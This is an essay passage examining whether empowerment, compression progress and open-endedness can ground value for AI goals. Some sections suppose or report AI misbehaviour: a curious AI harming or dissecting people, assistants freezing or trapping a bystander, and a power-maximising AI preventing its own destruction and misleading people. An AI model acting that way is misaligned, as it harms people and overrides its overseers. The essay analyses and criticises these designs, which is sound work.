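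If control is useful for nearly every goal, an AI might be able to help people without finding out what they want. In the blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argues that a safe AI needn't learn a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people instead. He cites an experiment by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an assistant in a grid world opened a door for another agent without knowing that agent's goal. When the assistant planned far enough ahead, it also moved out of the way so the other agent could reach a reward at the end of a tunnel. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because a tunnel offers few options.

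In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people treat having fun and not suffering as ends in themselves, so an AI that cared only about their empowerment would want different things for them than they want for themselves. It would want people to acquire resources but not spend them, and would prefer people who shared that attitude.

Other commenters pointed out that people often give up options on purpose. Tourists do so when they spend a few hours in a deep-sea submarine, and protesters do so when they tie themselves to trees. One commenter mentioned an experiment in which an AI copilot helped a human pilot play a spacecraft-landing game. Researchers rewarded the copilot partly for the pilot's empowerment. When they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, because a landed craft has fewer places to go.

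Cannell answered that the game was too short. A real pilot with limited fuel and years of life ahead would have more options after landing safely than after running out of fuel in the air. He argued more generally that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises an agent's power gets closer to the plan that best serves its values as the agent looks further ahead. That may be right about the early stages of a long plan. A person who wants to travel the world and a person who wants to found an orchestra may both benefit from saving money for ten years.

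People eventually have to use up some of their power, and an AI that always wants them to have more power in future will always have a reason to discourage this. Cannell accepts that buying a nice meal uses up empowerment, and that an agent concerned only with empowerment would save the money. He proposes that the AI learn what people value in the short term and use empowerment only for the long term, which is why his title includes the word "almost". This is a sensible change to the design, but in making it he concedes the instrumentalist's point, because the long-term power serves values that it doesn't itself supply.

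### Why evolution might make a means feel like an end

People and animals often want learning and control for their own sake, which may seem odd if these are only means. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto offered an explanation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They distinguished an agent's fitness, which evolution selects for, from its rewards, which the agent learns to pursue. An agent may achieve the greatest fitness when it is rewarded for something other than fitness.

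They tested this with simulated animals in a small grid world containing two boxes. An animal's fitness was the number of times it ate. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food in the first half of the animal's life, so nothing it did during that time could raise its fitness. The researchers used a computer to search many possible reward functions for the one that led animals to eat most over their whole lives.

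The best reward function rewarded the animal both for eating and for having the boxes open. Animals with this reward function played with the boxes in their youth, when there was no food, and were good at opening them by the time food arrived. Animals rewarded only for eating had no reason to practise before then.

The animal opens boxes as an end in itself. It doesn't know that food is coming, and would keep opening boxes if food never came. Yet the search selected this reward only because opening boxes helped the animals eat. The experiment was simple, and the researchers chose which rewards the computer could consider, so it shows how a taste for play could evolve, not how it did. But it fits Byrnes's point well. People can want fun as an end even if the taste for it exists because it helped their ancestors survive.

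Given this explanation, Sharon Street's reasoning about evolved values implies that our feeling that learning is worthwhile in itself is poor evidence that it is. But the explanation doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken. Parental love also helped our ancestors to have descendants, yet few people conclude that children matter only as a means to having descendants.

### Whether they are valuable *only* as means

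The usefulness of learning and control is weaker evidence that they are good than the theorems may suggest. The drug test is worth 0.5 to a doctor who wants to cure the patient, and just as much to a poisoner who wants the patient to stay ill, since it shows which drug to avoid. A means to nearly every goal is a means to nearly every bad goal, and an average over all possible goals includes the cruel ones. So instrumentalists should say that control is good when it serves good goals and bad when it serves bad ones, not that it is good because it is useful for most goals.

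Defenders of this argument also need to show that learning and control are valuable only as means. Both are extremely useful, but they could also be valuable for their own sake. Friends help each other move house, for example, but it doesn't follow that friendship is valuable only as a way of getting help.

The theorems can't settle whether learning and control are valuable only as means. Good's theorem takes the agent's utilities as given, and the sheet of coin tosses scored 0 because the example assigned value only to the cure. If we also assigned a value of 0.01 to knowing how the tosses fell, the sheet would score 0.01. Using the original 0 as evidence that such knowledge has no final value would therefore be circular.

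Kreps's theorem doesn't support this argument either, because somebody who values options as ends can make the same choices as somebody who values them as means. Somebody might value options purely for their own sake and rank menus by counting the items. This person meets all of Kreps's conditions, so the theorem implies that they choose as if they were keeping their options open in case their tastes change. They can be given one possible taste for each item, under which that item is worth 1 and the others nothing. A menu of eight items then scores 8, the same as its count.

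The missing argument would have to compare two situations that differ only in some extra knowledge or control that nobody will ever use or enjoy. If the addition makes things no better, it has no final value. An instrumentalist would have to show this for every kind of knowledge and control, and then argue that, since usefulness explains all the cases where they do seem valuable, there is no need to suppose they have final value too.

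This argument is persuasive for the coin tosses and the six rooms that nobody has reason to enter. But those are the easiest cases for the instrumentalist, since the order of ten tosses must be among the least interesting things a person could know. The view covers all knowledge, so one convincing exception, perhaps an understanding of how the universe began, would refute it.

Subtracting a skill's usefulness to see whether any value remains may also give the wrong answer. Shelly Kagan argued in 1998 that something can be valuable for its own sake partly because of its relations to other things. In his best-known example, the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth preserving for its own sake because of what Lincoln did with it. If Kagan is right, a skill might be valuable for its own sake partly because it is useful. Removing its usefulness would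 then remove that value too, and we would wrongly conclude that the skill was never valuable for its own sake.

The instrumentalist can still appeal to evolution. If useless knowledge still seems slightly valuable when we imagine it, this may be because curiosity was useful to our ancestors and persists even when we stipulate that there is nothing to gain. That may well be true, but pain was useful to our ancestors too, so an instrumentalist who explains away the appeal of knowledge in this way has to say why the same explanation doesn't undermine the badness of pain. Perhaps the difference is that pain plainly stays bad after it stops being useful. A toothache hurts just as much after it has prompted someone to see a dentist, and we can be sure it is still bad without imagining a special case.

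## Bad goals that score high and good goals that score low

We can test the grounding claim more directly than with cases of useless knowledge, which are hard to judge. If a high score is what makes a goal good, the goals with the highest scores should be good, and good goals should score well. Bad goals that score high and good goals that score low would therefore be counterexamples, like the squint and the careful burglar that Hume used against Wollaston.

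Bad goals that score high and good goals that score low count against different claims. Someone defending the score can always say that a bad goal with a high score is good in one respect and bad overall, just as a stolen meal is still nourishing. So the most useful examples are goals with an enormous score that seems to make them no better. A good goal that scores zero shows only that something besides the score can make a goal good. This is a problem for Ringstrom and Schrater, who offer empowerment gain as a theory of value, but not for someone who thinks control is one good thing among several.

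### The encryption device

In October 2009, Schmidhuber spoke about compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a New York conference on the future of AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who asked him a question afterwards, remembers him proposing that compression progress is the best and most moral goal to give an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art.

The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that live-blogged the talk, reports Schmidhuber's remarks on dark rooms, music and caricature, but none about morality. Schmidhuber also claims less in his own writing. In his paper on compression progress, he says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside as well as to satisfy their curiosity. On his web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he combines external and curiosity rewards, for instance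 by adding them. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he says that the survivors will define what is good, which would also leave compression progress with no special claim to be moral.

In *Taking the AI's Perspective*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares nevertheless attribute to Schmidhuber the view that superintelligent AIs should have a single overriding goal of finding simple explanations. The proposal is worth testing whatever he intended, because compression progress looks like the most promising of the measures, given its link with science and art.

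Yudkowsky's counterexample is a device that makes secrets and then gives them away. Suppose it picks a random 256-bit key, uses the key to encrypt a billion ones, and shows the result to the AI. Good encryption makes the ones look random, so the AI has to store all billion bits. Then the device reveals the key. The AI can now replace the billion bits with the key, the encryption program and the instruction to encrypt a billion ones. If the program and the instruction take up 10,000 bits, the reward is

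1,000,000,000 − 10,000 − 256 = 999,989,744 bits.

Both encodings describe the same history, so Schmidhuber's rule against earning reward by moving somewhere simpler doesn't apply. The device can then pick a new key and start again.

It would be hard for any other activity to do better. An agent can always store its observations uncompressed, so it can't save more bits than it has taken in. Schmidhuber estimates that a human brain has room for a lifetime of sensory input at about 100,000 bits a second. At that rate the AI would read the device's output in a little under three hours, then save more than 99.99% of those bits. Astronomy can't match this, because telescope images contain noise that no theory can compress. An AI that maximised compression progress might learn enough science to build these devices, but would have little reason to learn more.

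If we call it cheating for the AI to hide things from itself, and count only data it didn't create, then artists lose their reward too, and Schmidhuber uses the theory to explain why artists make new patterns as well as why other people enjoy them. The rule also wouldn't help if a second AI built the devices.

Adding external rewards makes little difference. If a meal earns the agent 100 points and each saved bit earns 1, a single round with the device earns as many points as about ten million meals. A designer could make saved bits count for less, but that means choosing how much understanding is worth compared with food, and the formula gives no basis for that choice.

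Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar example by Steve Rayhawk and works out when it succeeds. Rayhawk used a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long sequence that looks random. An agent first sees the sequence and then learns the seed. How much it gains depends on how it counts computing time:

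- If computing time costs nothing, the agent gains nothing. Before it learns the seed, it can store a short piece of the sequence together with a program that tries every seed until one fits. That already encodes the whole sequence in about as few bits as the seed.
- If each doubling of computing time costs 1 bit, the agent gains very little. For a seed of n bits, the saving is about log₂ n, which is 8 bits for a 256-bit seed.
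- If the agent can't try all the seeds, it gains almost the full length of the sequence. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit seeds, so no real computer could try them all.

Schmidhuber proposed compression progress for agents with limited computing power, like those in the last case. The counterexample applies to any agent that could be built, though not to an ideal agent with unlimited time.

Looks suggests weighting data by importance, so that compressing images of faces or the contents of books counts but compressing a pseudorandom sequence does not. In his view, even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they grow out of people's bodily experience. Some such weighting is probably needed, but using it means giving up the grounding claim, because two discoveries that save the same number of bits can then differ in value depending on what they are about.

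Another repair is to reward an agent only for learning how the world works. Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter described such an agent in 2013. It starts with many hypotheses about the laws behind its observations, including laws that involve chance, and its reward is its information gain about which hypothesis is true. Once the agent knows that the device picks keys at random, it learns nothing about the laws from seeing which key is picked, so it gets no reward. For the same reason, it gets no reward from white noise.

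This is the best answer to the encryption device, but many trivial facts aren't noise. For example, a warehouse might hold thousands of bent coins, each with its own unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely, tossing one coin a hundred times yields about 2.7 bits of information about its bias, and each of the other coins would yield as much again. The test that showed which drug would cure the patient yielded only 1 bit.

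The more recent *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is how to predict where an agent will make compression progress next. It treats interestingness as a rule of thumb for this. Better predictions would help an agent find whatever scores high, including the encryption device.

### Musk's maximally curious AI

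In 2023, while discussing his new company xAI, Elon Musk proposed making AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He expected an AI that tried to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

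Musk made a usefulness claim when he recommended curiosity, because he expected it to protect people. The objections to his claim are still relevant to the grounding claim, because they describe what an agent with a very high score might do.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrote in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists are very interested in fruit flies, but their interest rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might learn more from dissecting a few thousand people and simulating the rest. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually learn enough about them and move on.

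An AI that sought learning progress would lose interest in people once its predictions of them stopped improving, because studying them would then score zero. But Musk's plan works only if that never happens.

Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. Its trainers could only reward behaviour that looked curious, and many goals would produce that behaviour. For example, the AI might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and later realise that this would be easiest if the solar system were empty. This is mainly an engineering problem, but it also shows how many things "curious" can mean. Alexander still thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, provided it wasn't the only one.

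In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares make two objections to Musk's related plan for a "truth-seeking" AI. The first is that nobody knows how to give an AI an exact goal. Their evidence is that xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well supported. The incident doesn't show that truth would be a bad goal, because Grok wasn't reliably pursuing truth.

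Their other objection does apply to the goal itself. They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free isn't an efficient way to produce truths. The encryption device makes this more plausible, at least for an AI that measures truth in bits, because a machine that picks keys uses far less energy than a planet full of people.

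An AI's interest in people wouldn't by itself make them safe. Schmidhuber has made opposing predictions about this interest, both of them reassuring. The Hindu headlined a 2017 interview with him *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, but in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* he says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in each other, and gives this as a reason not to fear them. If he is right that people would be safe either way, something other than the AIs' interest must be protecting them.

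### Good goals with low scores

Suppose a dying woman asks a friend to burn a bundle of letters unread, and the friend promises to do it. Nobody else knows the letters exist. If the friend keeps them, she can later read them, publish them, burn them or leave them in a drawer, which makes four possible outcomes, or 2 bits. Once she burns them, only one outcome remains, so keeping her promise lowers her empowerment by 2 bits. She also learns nothing by burning them, while reading them might have taught her a good deal. She scores better on every measure by breaking her promise, yet most people would say she has a strong reason to keep it.

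Nobody will ever know whether she kept this promise, so a defender can't say that keeping it would earn her trust and open up options, as keeping most promises does. Breaking it might make her more likely to break others, but that seems a poor explanation of what she owes her friend.

Rest scores well when it restores a person's strength, just as recharging the battery scored well for the robot. But someone who isn't tired can enjoy an afternoon in a garden without becoming any stronger or better informed. That afternoon scores 0 on every measure, even though it was a good way to spend the time.

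Finishing a work can score lower than leaving it unfinished. A novelist with eight possible endings in mind has 3 bits of control over how her book ends, and none after she sends one to the printer. She may have stopped learning from the book months earlier. Publication could give her new options by bringing money and readers, but if she always kept her endings open, she would never publish a novel.

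Someone might sit all night with a friend who will die by morning whatever anyone does. This visitor has little control over what happens and probably learns little. A visitor who came to find out what dying is like might score higher for information gain, but most people would think less of that visitor.

The visitor does have some control, because the friend can die comforted or alone. Those two outcomes give the visitor 1 bit of empowerment. But empowerment measures what the visitor *can* bring about, so a visitor who stands silently by the door has the same 1 bit as one who holds the friend's hand.

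### How the settings change the ranking

The score of an ordinary goal can also change when nothing about the goal does. In the walled yard, fetching the key raised the number of outcomes within the robot's reach from 2 to 8, a gain of 2 bits. Suppose we replace the robot's camera with one that shows only whether the robot is indoors or outdoors. Without the key, it can already get into a shed or stay outside. With the key it can reach eight places, but its sensors merge them into the same two outcomes. The gain is now

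log₂ 2 − log₂ 2 = 0 bits.

Now suppose the new camera can tell 1,024 colours apart, and the robot finds a paint pot that can mix any of them. It can combine each of its 2 original outcomes with any of 1,024 wall colours, giving 2,048 outcomes, or 11 bits. The paint pot therefore adds 10 bits, five times as many as the key that would let the robot out of the yard.

Even a person with excellent colour vision would want the key more than the paint if they were locked in a yard. Ringstrom and Schrater could reasonably reply that value is relative to the agent, and that paint is worth more to an agent that can see colour, but this doesn't explain why that person would prefer the key.

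The time horizon has a similar effect. Suppose the robot can go into a workshop, where it can quickly bring about any of 16 outcomes, or into a long tunnel that leads to a town. Its empowerment after each choice depends on how many actions ahead it looks:

| Goal | 3 actions ahead | 20 actions ahead | Further ahead than the robot will last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the workshop | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 16 outcomes, 4 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |
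| Enter the tunnel | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 1,024 outcomes, 10 bits | 1 outcome, 0 bits |

The workshop is better over 3 actions, but the tunnel is better over 20. The last column is all zeros because a robot with a permanently dead battery observes nothing, whatever it did before. So a longer horizon isn't always more accurate, and the designer has to decide how far ahead the robot should look.

Scores also depend on whose control we count. Suppose two robots share the yard and there is one key. The robot with the key has 3 bits of empowerment and the other has 1. If the second robot steals the key, the theft scores +2 bits when we count only the thief, −2 when we count only the victim, and 0 when we add the two.

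In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where assistants served a user and ignored a bystander, each world was a grid of 5 by 5 squares with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved to new squares whenever they reached them. The researchers trained some assistants to raise the user's empowerment over the next three actions, and others to work out the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened than when the assistant acted at random. The table gives the percentage of 100 random layouts in which they did:

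| What the assistant could do | Assistant raises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The highest figure, 96%, came from assistants that inferred a particular goal. The assistants that used empowerment did better in every row, though the differences in the first two rows could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop it. The other assistants expected the bystander to move randomly, so they had less reason to stop it from moving.

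This somewhat supports empowerment as an engineering tool, but the assistants that used it still harmed the bystander in at least a quarter of the layouts. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and, unable to pull them back, stood on the goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant left it there because moving the box wouldn't have helped the user.

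Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's. They gave both people equal weight, but say there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new assistant raised it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, users reached fewer of their goals.

### Fair measures of human power

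Heitzig and Potham (2025) made the most careful attempt to decide whose power counts, and how much, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They revised it the following year in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Their AI tries to increase the power of everyone it affects without guessing what any of them wants.

For each goal a person might have, the AI estimates C, the probability that the person would reach it, with a discount for delay and an allowance for human error. One person's power is then

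power of one person = log₂ Σ C²,

where the sum covers all the possible goals. Squaring C makes a reliable choice count for more than an unreliable one. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different prizes in all, can reach each prize with probability 1/2, which makes log₂ (4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases.

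The revised version combines the power of different people as follows:

power of everybody = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × power of one person).

The number ξ controls how much the AI favours the weak. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1 bit. If one has 3 bits and the other has 1, their combined score is about 0.68 bits. Stealing the key no longer helps, because the score is the same whichever person has the 3 bits.

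In a test of the 2025 version, a robot had to help a person behind a locked door without knowing where the person wanted to go. In all five runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. This is encouraging, though the world was tiny and had only one person in it.

The fairness comes from requirements that Heitzig and Potham add by hand. The revised version includes these:

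| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Neutrality | Every possible goal counts in the same way, whatever it is |
| Reliability | Making a likely goal likelier is worth more than making an unlikely one likelier by the same amount |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference which person has the power |
| Inequality aversion | Moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement |
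| Limited trade-off | Some losses to one person outweigh any gain to another who began with equal power |
| Focus on the powerless | Adding an all-powerful person leaves the score unchanged |
| Impatience | Power is worth more now than later |

Many of these are attractive, but none follows from the idea of information or control, and Heitzig and Potham don't claim otherwise. They borrow several from welfare economics, and begin by noting that philosophers from different traditions have defended a duty to empower others. In the revised paper, they call ξ and five other numbers in their formulas "normative parameters".

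The trade-offs the AI would accept depend heavily on ξ. Suppose everybody has 1 bit, a single choice between two things, and the AI could take away one person's choice to give others more. With ξ = 1, no gain to just one other person can justify this, but large enough gains to two others can. With ξ = 10, it takes large enough gains to 1,024 others. Somebody has to decide how many people's gains should outweigh one person's last choice, because we can't work that out by counting bits.

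The revised paper also leaves open how finely to divide the world, which goals to include and who counts as human. So a person with the paint pot still gets 10 bits if each of the 1,024 shades is listed as a separate goal.

Some of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham predict looks undesirable. The AI would probably prevent people from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might also mislead people about how others will behave, if true beliefs would leave everyone with less power. *A Fair Objective* comments that the AI would do these things only when they increased human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear whether they are undesirable. The paper also suggests adding a penalty for misleading people.

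### Should the scores correct our judgements?

A defender of the grounding claim can take that comment further and argue that all these counterexamples rely on intuitions about which goals are good, which the measure was supposed to replace with something better. Moral intuitions have often been badly wrong. For centuries many people saw nothing wrong with slavery, and a theory that had to match their intuitions could never have corrected them. Intuitions about encryption devices may be especially unreliable, because nobody has experience of minds that would want one.

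It would be a mistake to reject a theory because of one odd result. But a theory has to explain a good deal before it justifies overriding people's judgements, as the discovery that water is H₂O did. The main support for empowerment gain as a theory of value is that it explains why keys, tools and money are worth having, and people's judgements about keys are themselves intuitions. A defender who relies on them needs a reason to ignore judgements about promises, which most people hold at least as firmly.

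A separate objection, which doesn't rely on moral intuitions, is that the scores depend on the settings. The key gains 2 bits with one camera and 0 with another, and the workshop and the tunnel swap ranks when the horizon changes. Before anyone can use the measure to correct a judgement, someone has to choose the camera, the horizon and the people to count. Defenders who choose the settings that give sensible answers are using the intuitions that the measure was supposed to replace. If they choose in some other way, they need a reason to think that those settings reveal what is good.

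Defenders could instead say that learning and control are among several things that make goals good. Good goals with low scores don't count against this view, because it can include promises and friendship too. But an agent that accepts it can't choose its goals by counting bits alone. The woman with the letters would have to weigh 2 bits of control against her promise, and the formula doesn't specify how many bits the promise is worth.

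## Whether knowledge and open-endedness are good in themselves

A defender of the measures can reply to the instrumentalist that some of what the measures track is valuable for its own sake. Knowledge is the oldest candidate. Two more recent ones are open-endedness, which is the continuing production of things that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from, and the complexity of objects that took a long time to form.

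### Two equally happy worlds

G. E. Moore's method of isolation tests whether something has final value by imagining a universe that contains only that thing and asking whether that universe would be good. The thing can't be useful there, so any value it has must be final. In *Principia Ethica*, Moore compared a beautiful world with an ugly one, neither of which anybody would ever see, and judged the beautiful one better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he soon became less sure of this judgment. Later in the same book he said that beauty on its own has little value and may have none, and in 1912 he implied that it has none.

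To apply the test to discovery, imagine two worlds that will end on the same day. Their inhabitants are equally happy and safe, and live equally long. In the settled world, people sing their grandparents' songs, practise their grandparents' crafts and find out nothing that their grandparents didn't know. In the inventive world, people keep discovering how nature works and making new kinds of music and machinery.

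Many people would say that the inventive world is at least slightly better. If they are right, something besides happiness has final value. But the comparison doesn't show what it is, because the inventive world has more knowledge, achievement and variety. The stipulations are also hard to keep to, because discovery usually brings medicines and excitement, and anyone who pictures those has given the inventive world extra happiness.

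Moore himself might have thought the two worlds about equally good. In *Principia Ethica* he gave the highest value to personal affection and the enjoyment of beauty, which the settled world could have in full. He thought knowledge had little or no value in itself, though he may have changed his mind by 1912. He also saw no special value in creating beautiful things rather than contemplating them.

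Moore's principle of organic unities gives a good reason to compare whole worlds instead of isolating knowledge completely. It holds that a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of its parts. Suppose a happy life is worth 10, knowledge without happiness is worth 0, and a happy life with knowledge is worth 12. Adding knowledge to a happy life would then add 2, even though a universe containing only joyless knowledge would be worth nothing.

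### Knowledge and the grains of sand

In the first of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Hurka (2024) defends a perfectionist view of knowledge. Perfectionists hold that some things make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them, and Hurka counts knowledge and achievement among these.

Much knowledge seems worthless, which is the obvious difficulty for the view that knowledge is good in itself. The philosopher Ernest Sosa gave the example of someone at the beach who counts the grains in a handful of sand. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) asks whether a person who turns down an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed anything.

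In his second lecture, Hurka recalls an interviewer asking him whether it is intrinsically good to know how many grains of sand are on the beach at Coney Island. He now says that such trivial knowledge has minimal value, so going out of one's way to get it almost always means missing something better. He also considers a threshold of significance below which knowledge has no value at all, but finds it implausible that a great many items just below the threshold would be worth less than a single item just above it.

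On Hurka's account, generality makes knowledge significant. A truth is worth more if it covers more of the world, and if the person has used it to explain more of what else they know. The laws of motion cover much of the world and can explain many other truths, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn concerns one lawn at one time and explains almost nothing. Hurka adds that value can't rise in proportion to scope, since one scientific law would then be worth vastly more than any particular fact.

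The record of ten coin tosses rightly ranks low on this account, because it covers only ten events and explains nothing else. A geologist in 1950 who thinks the continents are as likely to move as not gains 1 bit of information by learning that they move, but that fact helps explain why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, why similar fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic and where earthquakes happen. Most people would say that this is better to know than the tosses, even for someone who will never use either.

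Information gain can't reflect this difference, because it depends only on probabilities. If the sheet recorded ten independent and equally uncertain facts about the origin of life, reading it would still yield 10 bits. The geologist's answer also doesn't yield extra bits by bearing on many other questions. Information gain never exceeds the entropy of the observation, so the answer to a yes-or-no question can't yield more than 1 bit about anything.

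A defender could instead add up the gains question by question. If the answer about the continents settles 1,000 other questions that were each evenly balanced, it scores 1,000 bits, so generality gets some credit. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort the possible sequences of ten tosses into "yes" and "no". Each defines a question that the sheet answers, such as whether the first two tosses were the same or whether the number of heads was even. The sheet still scores higher unless somebody decides that most of these questions don't count.

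Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, defends the idea that inquiry might aim simply at more truth. He says that the usual counterexamples compare single sentences, but sentences contain different amounts of truth, so counting them is like measuring whisky by the number of swigs. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only that Affan has a daughter. Similarly, a sentence about how stars form from collapsing clouds of hydrogen may contain more truth than one giving the distance between two grains of sand. If he is right, preferring the sentence about stars doesn't show that anything matters besides the amount of truth.

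Treanor's reply is a good objection to the way philosophers usually present the problem, but it doesn't help the case for information gain. The reply works because there is no agreed measure of how much truth a sentence contains. Bits would provide one, and by that measure the tosses contain ten times as much as the answer about the continents. So a defender of bits has to say that the tosses are better to know, or admit that something besides quantity matters. Treanor needn't accept bits as a measure of truth, since they depend on what a person expected beforehand.

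Other philosophers think the value of knowledge depends on what people are curious about. Treanor quotes William Alston, who limited the aim of acquiring true beliefs to matters "of interest or importance to us". *Getting it Right* ties epistemic value, the value of cognitive successes such as true belief, to the goals of inquiry, the practice of asking and answering questions. This explains why the Topeka phone book isn't worth learning. But an answer then has this value only if somebody already wants it, whereas the measures were supposed to show what an agent should want. The view also implies, oddly, that counting sand is worthwhile if someone is interested enough in the total.

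Perhaps understanding is what has final value. *Value of Understanding*, which considers whether understanding is worth more than knowledge, quotes Catherine Elgin's remark that separate insights "coalesce into an understanding of a subject, discipline, or field of study". Compression progress is the measure closest to understanding, because a short program that reproduces many observations resembles a law that explains many facts. But the encryption device example showed that an agent can make enormous compression progress without understanding anything that matters.

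To deal with such cases, Hurka suggests dividing truths into kinds, so that learning more truths of a kind one already knows adds little or nothing. A billion encrypted digits would then count for hardly more than one. This division, which Hurka says is not found in nature, reflects a judgement about which varieties of knowledge are worth having, and counting bits could not replace that judgement.

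### The value of endless novelty

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness precisely. An observer watches a system produce a series of things, which they call artifacts, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

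- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later artifact T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

The simplest case is an error of T − t:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error about artifact 4 | Error about artifact 5 | Error about artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors increase along each row because later artifacts are harder to predict, and decrease down each column because the observer has learned from the earlier ones. White noise fails the test because it stops being novel once the observer works out that it is noise. A television that keeps switching to an unrelated channel also fails, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next.

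Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is watching. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, and a superintelligent alien may find nothing new in them, but an aerospace engineering student finds them both novel and learnable. It also depends on how long the observer watches. An AI agent called AdA, which learned to solve a huge variety of tasks in a simulated world, stopped producing much novelty after about a month of training.

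There is a strong case that open-ended processes *produce* valuable things. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued that the stepping stones to a great discovery seldom resemble it, so people who aim straight for the discovery tend to miss the stepping stones. Hughes and colleagues point to POET, a system that trains many agents in gradually changing landscapes and sometimes moves an agent from one landscape to another. Some agents eventually cope with landscapes that no agent could master through direct training.

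This is a claim about usefulness, and Hughes and colleagues don't treat the products as good merely because they are new. They warn that an open-ended system might spend its effort on obscure theorems and useless proteins, and they want ways to steer it towards what is safe and useful. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) similarly say that the abilities of robots designed to learn as much as possible will help or harm people depending on the tasks and the setting.

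The claim that open-endedness is valuable in itself needs a different argument, and the best one starts from repetition. Leibniz wrote in *Theodicy* (1710) that it would hardly be reasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had almost all human values but never got bored, and so replayed one excellent experience forever. Most people would find this a terrible waste, even if every moment were as pleasant as possible.

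Suppose that repeating a good experience adds no value. If there are 1,000 different good experiences, each worth 1, a world limited to these stops improving once all of them have occurred, with a total value of 1,000. A world that keeps producing new ones of the same worth can eventually exceed any total. The new experiences would also have to be learnable, because otherwise people couldn't appreciate what was new about them.

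The argument is persuasive about variety, but the claim that repetition adds nothing goes too far. A child's happy afternoon isn't worthless because another child had one just like it. The argument also depends on the 1,000 experiences being good to begin with. A government might issue an endless series of tax forms, each more intricate than the last but easier to follow for anyone who had studied the earlier ones. The forms would satisfy the definition of open-endedness, but it is hard to believe that they would make the world better.

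Open-endedness also depends on the observer, since the same series of aircraft is open-ended for the student but not for the mouse. This is a problem if, as Moore held, a thing's intrinsic value can depend only on what the thing is like in itself. A defender could reject Moore's restriction, as some philosophers do, or could say that the student's continued learning from the series has value. But the second reply seems to place the value in the student's growing knowledge.

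Valuing open-endedness for its own sake can conflict with valuing knowledge. Hughes and colleagues describe a person reading Wikipedia articles on a narrow subject. The articles would be open-ended for the reader only until the reader had understood them all. Somebody who values knowledge would call this success, but somebody who values open-endedness for its own sake would have to regret that the articles were no longer open-ended, and might prefer that the reader had learned more slowly.

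### Complexity with a long history

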